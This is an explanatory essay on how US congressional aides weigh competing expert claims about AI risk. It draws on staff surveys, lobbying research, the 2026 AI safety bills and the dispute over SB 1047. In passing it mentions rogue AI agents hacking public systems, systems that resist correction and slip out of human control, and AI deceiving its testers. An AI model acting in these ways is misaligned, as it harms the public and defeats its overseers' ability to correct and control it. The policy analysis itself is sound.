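# How generalist legislative staff judge competing expert claims about AI risk

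## What legislative staff do and what they are asked to believe about AI

Members of the United States Congress vote on more subjects than anyone could master, so they employ aides to read, meet people, draft and advise. Most policy aides are generalists who each cover several areas and have no specialist training in most of them. Artificial intelligence is now one of those areas. Scientists, company executives, advocates and lobbyists give staff very different accounts of how dangerous AI is, in most cases while asking them to support or stop a bill. The aide then has to advise an elected official on whom to believe, usually within days and without being able to check the technical arguments.

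Research in several fields bears on how aides judge competing expert claims and how they could do it better. Political scientists have studied which sources congressional staff trust, economists have worked out when a listener should believe someone with a stake in the answer, and philosophers have asked how a lay person can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Most of this work predates the current dispute over AI.

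### Who does what

A legislator's own aides make up the personal office. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, split between Washington and the district. Senators have more staff, and those from more populous states have larger budgets. The chief of staff runs the office and is usually the member's closest political adviser. The legislative director supervises the policy aides and settles most recommendations before they reach the member. A handful of legislative assistants work under the director and divide the policy subjects among themselves.

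AI doesn't fit neatly into the issue areas that legislative offices divide among their staff. It may go to the aide who covers telecommunications, the judiciary aide (because of copyright), or the defense aide, and the same person may also cover farming and veterans. In many state legislatures, aides cover an even wider range of issues, and some members share an aide.

Committee staff work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member. They cover fewer subjects than aides in personal offices and know them better. They draft bill text, suggest witnesses and write the memos that members read before a hearing, and personal offices of the same party rely heavily on them. Their jobs depend on elections. The House majority customarily controls about two thirds of each committee's staff money, so some of the better-informed Republican aides will probably lose their posts in January after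 the Democrats' victory in November 2026.

Political scientists ran the Congressional Capacity Survey of congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. Both rounds came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so the survey is a rough guide to how staff work in 2026 but doesn't show what they now think about AI.

### What a staffer decides

An aide first decides whether to take a meeting, then what to do with what the visitor said. Alexander Furnas, one of the survey's principal investigators, separates these steps in his dissertation *Outsourced Congress* (2020). As part of an experiment, the survey asked staff how likely they were to meet a given person, to use that person's information in preparing recommendations, and to side with the person when advising the boss. An aide may take one of these steps without the others, such as seeing a lobbyist out of courtesy and ignoring the handout,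 or using facts from the handout while recommending a vote against the lobbyist's position.

In a hearing, each member usually gets about five minutes with the witnesses. An aide writes the member's questions and has to guess beforehand where an expert's account is weakest.

Staff also help the member decide whether to cosponsor a bill, seek changes, vote for it or block it. The time they have varies widely. A comprehensive bill may sit in committee for a year. But when a senator asks for unanimous consent to pass a bill, it passes without a recorded vote unless a colleague objects, and an office may have only a few hours to decide whether to object.

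Furnas sets out rival theories of whose judgment an aide exercises. In one, staff are faithful agents who weigh information as their boss would. In another, they are independent agents with views of their own. In a third, they are motivated reasoners who judge evidence more favorably when it supports what they already believe. The theories imply different ways an aide could go wrong about AI. A faithful agent with a poorly informed boss will repeat the boss's errors, while a motivated reasoner adds new ones and may not notice.

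### Choosing between experts without being one

A legislative aide might meet two visitors on the same afternoon, both with doctorates in computer science and experience at leading AI companies. The first says that AI systems may escape human control within a few years. The second calls that speculation and warns that the proposed remedy would hand the industry to China. Both are articulate and cite papers, but the aide lacks the training to judge those papers. Asking another expert doesn't solve the problem, because the aide would still need a basis for choosing that expert.

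Legislative staff face the novice and expert problem, which is how someone who cannot assess the arguments can choose rationally between experts who disagree. A good legislative assistant may be excellent at reading people and at spotting which clause of a bill will cause trouble, and still have no independent view on whether a safety test measures what its designers intended.

The remaining evidence consists of signals, which are things a non-expert can observe and use to judge whether a claim or its source is reliable. Examples are credentials, past predictions, who pays the speaker's salary, how many other experts agree, and how the speaker handles a hostile question. These are all indirect evidence because they don't involve examining the argument itself. A signal is useful only to the extent that it occurs more often with sound claims than with unsound ones.

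Signals of credibility can become less reliable as people learn which ones aides reward and produce them without the quality they are supposed to show. An advocacy group can gather signatures from people with impressive titles in the wrong field. A company can show the one demonstration out of twenty that worked. Neither has to lie, which makes the tactic harder to catch. Aides therefore have reason to ask how hard any signal would be to produce if the claim behind it were false.

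### Why AI risk is harder than most subjects

Aides have to judge experts without being experts themselves on every subject in their portfolio. On most subjects, they eventually get evidence from outcomes. When someone predicts the effect of a tariff or a highway program, the aide can ask what happened after similar ones in the past.

The worst events that people fear from AI, such as a system permanently taking control from its makers, have not happened, so there are no past cases to count. There have been smaller incidents. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told congressional leaders that swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems, which had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The break-ins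 are direct evidence of that danger, but experts disagree about whether they are also a sign of a future permanent loss of control.

AI also changes faster than a legislative office's knowledge of it. According to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), the public knew AI two years earlier mainly as a research aid and image generator. By December 2026 the leading models were solving complex, multistep problems independently and writing their own internal code. An aide who studied AI carefully in 2024 is out of date on the facts, and so is an expert who formed a view then and stopped following the field. A confident claim that AI cannot do something is therefore hard to judge without knowing when it was made.

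Many of the people who know most about AI risk work, or until recently worked, for AI companies. They have used models that outsiders have not seen, but they also have salaries, shares and reputations at stake. Congress depends on them anyway. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Senate's main bipartisan talks on AI safety in 2026 began largely because a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

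AI companies' own warnings can be read in opposite ways. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted on the Senate floor that firms heading for the largest stock offerings in history would restrain themselves, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are burning through money, with safety as the cover story. President Trump has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He finds such requests suspicious, but one could as easily take them as a sign of sincerity. An aide who knows only that a speaker works for an AI company therefore has little basis for giving the speaker's claims more or less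 weight.

### What the visitors say

The claims that reach a staffer fall roughly into four positions, and plenty of people hold more than one.

One claim is that people may lose control of AI. Developers train frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, to carry out long tasks on their own, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. People who make this claim fear a point at which AI does most of the research, each generation improves the next faster than humans can check the work, and a system with aims its makers did not intend resists correction. This loop of AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked his party's leadership candidates to consider banning it in a letter his office published in November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, goes further and wants to pause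 advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems that far exceed human ability. The size of this risk depends largely on whether today's failures will grow along with the models' abilities or whether developers can fix them as they appear.

Another position is that the danger comes from misuse, such as a criminal or hostile state using an AI model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The key question is uplift, meaning how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. If a search engine would help an attacker almost as much, the model adds little. Hawley cites national security in calling for mandatory testing before release, and his case rests mainly on this kind of worry. A person can share it while finding talk of runaway machines absurd.

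Advocates for the third position point to harms already under way. Hickenlooper's letter mentions young people who find entry-level jobs gone, families worried about energy bills, and farmers who fear that data centers will drain scarce water. Others raise copyright or the safety of children who talk to chatbots. Some of these advocates are impatient with talk of catastrophe, and Wimbish and Dayen ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. Staff can check these claims more easily than the others because they can look at bills, wells and job figures, but it is often hard to show that AI caused the change.

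The last position is that the dangers are exaggerated. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, argues more mildly that Congress should not smother American innovation with burdensome rules, and many who agree with him add that China would gain from any American delay. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light-touch rules aimed at core concerns. Trump denies the danger, but someone could accept Londono's argument while believing that the danger is real and the remedy is bad.

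An aide can easily mistake a view about a bill for a view about the risk. On September 29, 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked an AI safety bill and in the same speech said that he shared the concerns behind it. He objected to how much power the bill gave a new board, so an office that recorded him as believing the risk was exaggerated would have misread him.

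Public opinion also can't settle which experts are right. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Members will and should care about those numbers, but the poll provides almost no evidence about whether a given model can help someone build a weapon.

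### The bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none of those had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill in mid-September on data centers' effect on electricity costs, which suggests that present harms are easier to legislate about.

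The most detailed House proposal began as a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors, and Ripon Advance summarized its terms in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the Senate, Hawley, Sanders and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, were each pressing a different measure by September, and senators expected none of them to move, as Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The main safety proposals looked like this:

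| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would require | Last reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan and others | Risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the size of the developer, under one national standard | Introduced July 23 | Ripon Advance |
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | A federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September | Solender |
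| House kill switch bill | Lieu, Moran | A shutdown control that a human can activate | Lieu promoting it in September | Solender |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz | Enforceable standards; government access to new models 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent national security threats | Cruz objected, September 29 | Roll Call |

Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Those talks had stalled by late September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, although Cruz insisted he was still working on it. On the day Cruz blocked the Safety Board bill, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, under which each company is responsible for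 developing its own technology safely.

In December the main bills were still in committee. Any that do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and several of them want a new committee on AI. Hickenlooper has suggested a Senate select committee, while Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, promises a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

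Any AI safety law passed in 2027 will need Republican votes. Hickenlooper estimated that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats, but most legislation needs 60 votes there, and overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress toward lighter rules. Republican aides will hear from the same experts as Democratic aides and judge them too.

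## Deciding who gets heard

Much of the selection of experts happens before an aide compares their claims about AI. Lobbyists choose which offices to visit, schedulers ignore some meeting requests, and aides phone people whose numbers they already have. An expert who doesn't reach the aide through one of these routes has no effect on the recommendation.

### Whom staff call first

Sheril Kirshenbaum, who trained as a fisheries biologist before becoming a Senate aide, later interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about where they get scientific information. *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Kirshenbaum, 2025) reports that none of them said they would call a scientist first to learn about a science issue. They began with the people closest at hand, such as party leaders, colleagues in other offices and industry lobbyists.

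Kirshenbaum gives the fuller account in her doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024), which reports 26 interviews held between March and September 2022. She asked staff where they would look for information on a group of persistent industrial chemicals, on genetically modified organisms and on climate change. Their answers were nearly the same for all three, partly because most knew too little about any of them to treat them differently. She then ranked ten sources by how often and how favorably staff mentioned them. From first to last, they were party leadership, committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues, government resources such as the Congressional Research Service, industry lobbyists, academic scientists, think tanks and non-governmental organizations.

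The dissertation ranks lobbyists only one place above scientists, while the article lists lobbyists among the first people staff call. Experience probably explains some of the difference. The longest-serving aides relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists, who remember what Congress tried before. Aides with less than three years in the job were more likely to use government reports and web searches.

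The interviews give only a rough picture of how senior staff work. Kirshenbaum found people through her own contacts and then through theirs, and 18 of the 26 had served under earlier administrations. She did the interviewing and most of the analysis alone. Even in a random sample of 26, finding no one who calls a scientist first would be compatible with about one aide in ten doing so. Scientists' findings may also reach an office indirectly, through a committee aide or a lobbyist who has read them.

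Party leaders, the source an aide turns to first, often have no settled answer on AI. Republican senators such as Hawley and Cruz disagree over safety rules. An aide who gets no clear position from party leaders will probably turn next to committee staff, the web and lobbyists she already knows.

One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that visitors bring in crises all day and that "95% of the time they're not telling the truth." Relying on familiar people is a reasonable defense, because a known contact has a reputation to lose. But an aide who built a network while working on farm bills and veterans' benefits may not know anyone who has tested a frontier model, and a stranger's warning of an AI catastrophe sounds like the other emergencies that visitors bring in.

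In a reply to Kirshenbaum in Issues in Science and Technology's *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, a George Mason University researcher reported that aides covering energy, natural resources and science found science relevant to more than 90 percent of their issues. They used it most often to argue for positions the office had already taken. When the office was undecided, they had much more trouble using it because they lacked time, could not find the information or did not know whom to contact. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarizes what appears to be the same research, which was based on 16 in-depth and 42 structured interviews with staff between 2017 and 2019. Aides whose boss is undecided on AI therefore most need an outside expert but are least likely to find one.

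### Lobbying as free labor

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as free labor for those legislators rather than an attempt to buy votes or change minds. Other writers call this help an information subsidy, meaning research, drafting and advice that lobbyists or advocates give free to offices that lack the time to do the work.

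Their argument starts from a legislative office's limited time. Influencing a policy takes effort, and the legislator cares about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialize, so they can produce a briefing or an amendment on their own subject far faster than a generalist can. A lobbyist's help lets the office do more of what it already wanted to do, without changing anyone's mind.

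Lobbyists prefer to help their strongest allies because those offices put more of the time saved into the lobbyist's issue. Suppose an office has 100 hours a month for policy work and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken an aide 10 hours. If the member's priorities stay the same, the office spends one of the saved hours on AI and nine on other subjects. An office that already spends half its time on AI would spend five of the saved hours on it.

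Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant, where the office has to contribute its own time to get the help. A lobbyist can suggest an amendment but can't introduce it, so an aide has to drop other work to help with it. If the lobbyist supplies one hour for each hour the aide spends, an office that keeps spending 10 hours on AI gets 20 hours of work. If the office responds by spending 15 hours, it gets 30 but has five fewer hours for other subjects.

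The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially effective ones such as committee leaders. They will leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided, who might waste the help. Public interest groups with no money for campaigns will also get access, because like-minded offices can use their research. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion mainly when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt.

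An office with no AI specialist should therefore get little help until its member leans one way. A member who has publicly worried about rogue AI will get bill text and hearing questions from safety groups, while one who has complained about red tape will get them from trade associations. Each aide sees competent work from groups that share the member's goal and little from the other side. Undecided offices get a rush of attention from all sides just before a close vote, when their aides have the least time to check claims. These predictions are extrapolated from a general theory that predates the AI dispute, but an aide can compare them with the office calendar.

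Hall and Deardorff worry little about dishonesty, because a lobbyist who wants what the legislator wants has no reason to mislead, and getting caught in a lie can end a career on Capitol Hill. They concede that the problem may return when allies share a goal but disagree about the particular policy. This is common with AI. A company and a member may both want a single national standard but disagree widely on how strict it should be. The theory also assumes that legislators know what they want. But a member's position on an AI safety bill may depend on whether runaway AI is a real danger, and help from one side, even if accurate, is a poor way to find out.

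### Who gets the senior person

The most careful evidence on access comes from a field experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016). In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organization, was seeking cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the schedulers of 191 House members, all from one party, to request a meeting with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email that called these people local campaign donors. The email to the other 127 offices called them local constituents. The emails were otherwise identical and did not say who had received the donations.

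| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Chance of so large a gap if the wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

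Describing the visitors as donors made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to who met them. Of the 64 offices that were told the visitors were donors, 12 sent someone senior, compared with 7 of the 127 that were not told. A legislative assistant might therefore meet both kinds of visitor and believe the office was open to everyone, while the chief of staff mostly saw the donors.

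Kalla and Broockman could not tell why offices responded this way. Staff may have hoped for money, or may have assumed that donors knew more or cared more. The experiment covered only one organization and one bill, and it does not show that meetings changed any decisions. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups. Still, the researchers changed only a few words in an email, and many lobbyists have a much closer relationship with the people they ask to meet. When a chief of staff comes back from a meeting impressed by someone's account of AI, the aide has reason to ask how the meeting came about.

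### Mistaking the visitors for everyone else

An aide who hears mostly from one kind of person may start to treat those views as typical. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested this with public opinion, where researchers can compare an aide's guess with polling estimates. In August 2016 they surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors and received 101 responses from 91 offices. They asked what share of people in the district or state would support each of five policies, including background checks on gun sales and limits on carbon dioxide.

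The aides guessed poorly. About 91 percent underestimated support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for carbon limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. More than 80 percent of the same aides had said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice.

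Years in Congress made no difference to how accurately aides judged constituents' opinions, and a close race at the next election generally didn't either. Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views, which went with larger errors, as did relying more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups. The link with interest groups is only a correlation. Nearly all the business groups in the survey were conservative and nearly all the membership groups liberal, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of representing business from the effect of being on the right. The pattern might differ on issues where business leaned left.

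They also ran an experiment on whether contact with donors changes aides' views. Hall and Deardorff's theory gives lobbyists little reason to try to change the views of allies. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people and said how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy that year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. The average count was 2.84 in the first group and 3.30 in the second, which implies that about 45 percent of aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a contributor. The margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be close to zero or close to 100 percent, and the question doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conversation. The result is weak evidence that lobbyists sometimes change minds as well as supply labor.

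Aides who judge expert opinion on AI by who turns up are making the same kind of inference as those who judge public opinion that way, but with less chance of correction, because offices at least see polls of the public. Suppose researchers are evenly split on a claim about AI, but one side can afford five visits to Congress for every one by the other. An aide who went by the meetings would conclude that five in six experts held the better-funded side's view.

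### Stories and expert briefings

Visitors also differ in how they make their case, some leading with evidence and others with a memorable example. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested the two approaches in late 2021. Working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they sent each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random. They published the results in *Policy Studies Journal* as *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

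Some emails contained a story about, for example, the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones. All invited the reader to a webinar on AI for legislators.

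Schiff and Schiff measured engagement as clicking on the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the background-only email, and expert information did about as well. Economic and ethical themes drew equal interest, whatever the legislator's party. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any AI law.

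A click shows that someone was interested, or possibly annoyed. The experiment did not measure what legislators believed about AI before or after, so it can't show that the story about Williams persuaded anyone that facial recognition was dangerous, or that a fact sheet informed anyone. It shows that a good story gets attention as easily as good data. Aides have reason to treat stories with some care, because one wrongful arrest proves that such arrests happen but gives almost no evidence of how often. A vivid account of an AI system deceiving its testers has the same limits.

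Legislatures with the fewest staff most need outside information about AI, but they were the least likely to accept it when it was offered.

### Who supplies the AI expertise

Companies with an interest in AI law can arrange for aides to meet experts. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, an affiliate of a technology trade association, took a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The guests included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. The companies want federal law to override state AI rules.

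Four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft to do that for three years. The trade association praised it, while the watchdog group Public Citizen said it stripped states of the power to respond to real harms. The timing proves little about the trip's influence on the draft, because a 269-page bill takes more than four days to write. The draft also required outside safety audits twice a year, although Shaw reports that the industry prefers voluntary standards. Lieu went on to promote his kill switch bill, so his aide's trip evidently didn't make his office simply repeat the industry's positions.

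The guest list fits the subsidy theory, since it favored people with unusual power over AI bills. The more serious problem is that the aides spent three days with knowledgeable people who mostly wanted the same thing. An ordinary office would need months to give those people's critics as many hours.

Other experts work in Congress as fellows, with an outside organization paying their salaries for a year or so. Kiri Wagstaff, who has a doctorate in computer science, worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022. In 2023 she became AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, through a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, as she recounted in a talk (Wagstaff 2026). A fellow with this kind of background can read a technical paper before a meeting and explain afterwards what the visitor left out. The George Mason researcher found that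 science and engineering fellows had less difficulty than regular staff finding and using scientific information.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected that the funding would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Some added that the licensing rules popular among people worried about catastrophe would protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals.

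Defenders answer that offices interview the fellows and choose whom to take, that a fellow works for the member and not for the funder, and that without outside money Congress would depend even more on company lobbyists. They are right that Congress pays too little to hire many people with these skills. But a funder can have influence without giving instructions, because it can decide which subjects get fellows and because people who already share its concerns are more likely to apply.

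The same reasoning applies to industry. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that refused every fellow whose funder has a stake in legislation might end up with no fellows. A less drastic precaution is to find out who pays each fellow, and to ask someone with no tie to that funder to read the fellow's memo on any bill the funder cares about.

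### Widening the sample

An office can start by checking whom it has been hearing from. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues learned from follow-up interviews that offices generally log every call, email and letter from constituents in a database. To track experts as well, an office would need only a few extra fields: who they work for, who funds that work, what they wanted, and whether they or the office asked for the meeting. After a couple of months, the aide may notice that nine of the last ten people to discuss AI came from companies, or from groups that one foundation supports.

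Lobbyists seldom seek out undecided offices, so staff have to make the calls themselves. A simple method is to ask each visitor to name the best-informed person who disagrees with them, then phone that person. Most serious experts can answer easily. One who says that no informed person disagrees has either found a rare point of consensus or hasn't looked for disagreement, and the next call should show which. An aide can also trade handouts with someone who covers AI for a member of the other party, which takes five minutes and brings in material meant for other offices.

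Republican aides have a particular reason to contact scientists themselves. Staff in both parties told Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly visit Democratic offices. When she was a Senate aide, the scientists who came to see her rarely planned to visit Republican offices, even those from their own state. Universities in the member's state are a good place to start, because staff were most likely to consult academics who worked there. The local computer science department may have nobody who has worked with the newest models, but someone there will usually know who has.

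State legislators with small staffs may be able to ask fellow legislators who have scientific or technical training. Rutgers (2024) describes a project that builds on earlier findings that such members often serve as trusted sources for their colleagues. In Congress, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already give offices nonpartisan advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes a new unit within the GAO to build long-term relationships between experts and ordinary members, starting with subjects such as AI where the parties have not yet taken sides. Aides can also hear a wider range of views from party-aligned think tanks, provided they consult more than one political side.

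All of this is much easier before a bill is moving. Senior staff rely on people they know, and an aide with a few hours to decide on a unanimous consent request will call existing contacts. The main AI safety bills are about to lapse, so an aide has at least a few weeks to add new ones.

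## Splitting a claim into parts and checking what can be checked

Experts who meet with an aide rarely make one claim at a time. A visitor might tell her, "Today's models already coach amateurs through dangerous lab work, next year's will design weapons, and this bill does nothing about it except punish startups, which we can't afford." That sentence combines a factual claim about current models, a forecast about next year's, an interpretation of the bill and a value judgement about how much harm to startups is too much. The visitor can be right about one part and wrong about the rest, so it helps to write the sentence down, split it and ask what would settle each part.

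| Part | What would settle it | Where to look first | What an hour can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Evidence that already exists | The paper or test behind the claim, then one researcher with no stake in the bill | Often enough to catch a flat falsehood |
| Forecast | Later events | The reasons the speaker gives | A list of assumptions, but no verdict |
| Reading of a bill | The words of one dated version | The definitions, then the committee staff's analysis | Usually a verdict, or a precise question for a lawyer |
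| Value judgement | The member's own priorities | The member | A clear choice for the member to make |

Some phrases need splitting again. "Punishes startups" may mean that the bill applies to small companies, which an aide can look up, or that investors would stop funding them, which nobody can know yet.

Claims about what a bill says deserve much of an aide's checking time, because she can probably judge them better than a computer scientist can. Checking them is fairly easy in California, where committee staff publish an analysis before a hearing, with the names and phone number of the people who wrote it. Congressional committees usually publish a report only when they send a bill to the floor, so before then an aide has to compare versions of the bill herself or ask committee staff.

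### The black box claim

People who favor AI safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes," meaning nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. In December 2023 Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a Senate forum on AI risk that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem," and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, which anyone can download and change (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

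Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in a 2023 briefing to the US President and again in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee in Britain. In the written evidence, the firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue."

Casado's sentence starts with a factual claim, that researchers can now explain what models do. He infers from it that open models are trustworthy, which supports his wider view that heavy regulation is unnecessary. His argument depends on the first claim, but he named no advance and cited no paper. In the same statement, he complained that people who warn of catastrophe offer "minimal or no data." An aide could have checked the claim within an hour by asking his office for a reference or phoning someone who works on interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models.

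Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the claim was false. Casado later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack had signed the firm's statement along with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and about a dozen others. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect." These replies come from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI. They knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Yudkowsky and Soares have strong views, but an admission by the other side is good evidence regardless of who reports it.

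Casado also treated AI models like ordinary open-source software, which programmers write and thousands of volunteers can read line by line to spot mistakes. A published AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers set by a training process, and people can download all of them without learning why the model gives a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because its engineers could have explained what each number in it meant.

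Interpretability has made real progress since 2023, so an aide would also be wrong to write in late 2026 that nobody understands anything about how models work. For example, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce investigated why a small model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. They found that the most active parts of the model were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he had become a convert to probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognize a particular pattern inside a model. He wants developers to combine several such methods, since each gives only some extra confidence that a system is safe.

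Researchers still can't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, or inspect one and certify that it has no dangerous aims. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, describes what the field had yet to solve. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* cites a later New York Times report that researchers were struggling to map even small parts of these systems. One Google DeepMind lead had lost faith in a popular technique after working on it for a year. SignalFire is a venture capital firm, so not all investors share Casado's 2023 view.

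### The fight over SB 1047

Claims about a bill are easier to check than claims about neural networks, provided the aide has the right version. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. It would have required companies developing the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The main threshold, which no public model had then reached, was a training run that used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists 12 versions of the bill between February and September, and nine staff analyses. The most useful is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a June 18 hearing, because staff printed the main provisions with the proposed amendments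 and replied to objections.

The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. It wrote that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The June text did require a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. But as Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. An officer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, so Y Combinator's claim was false.

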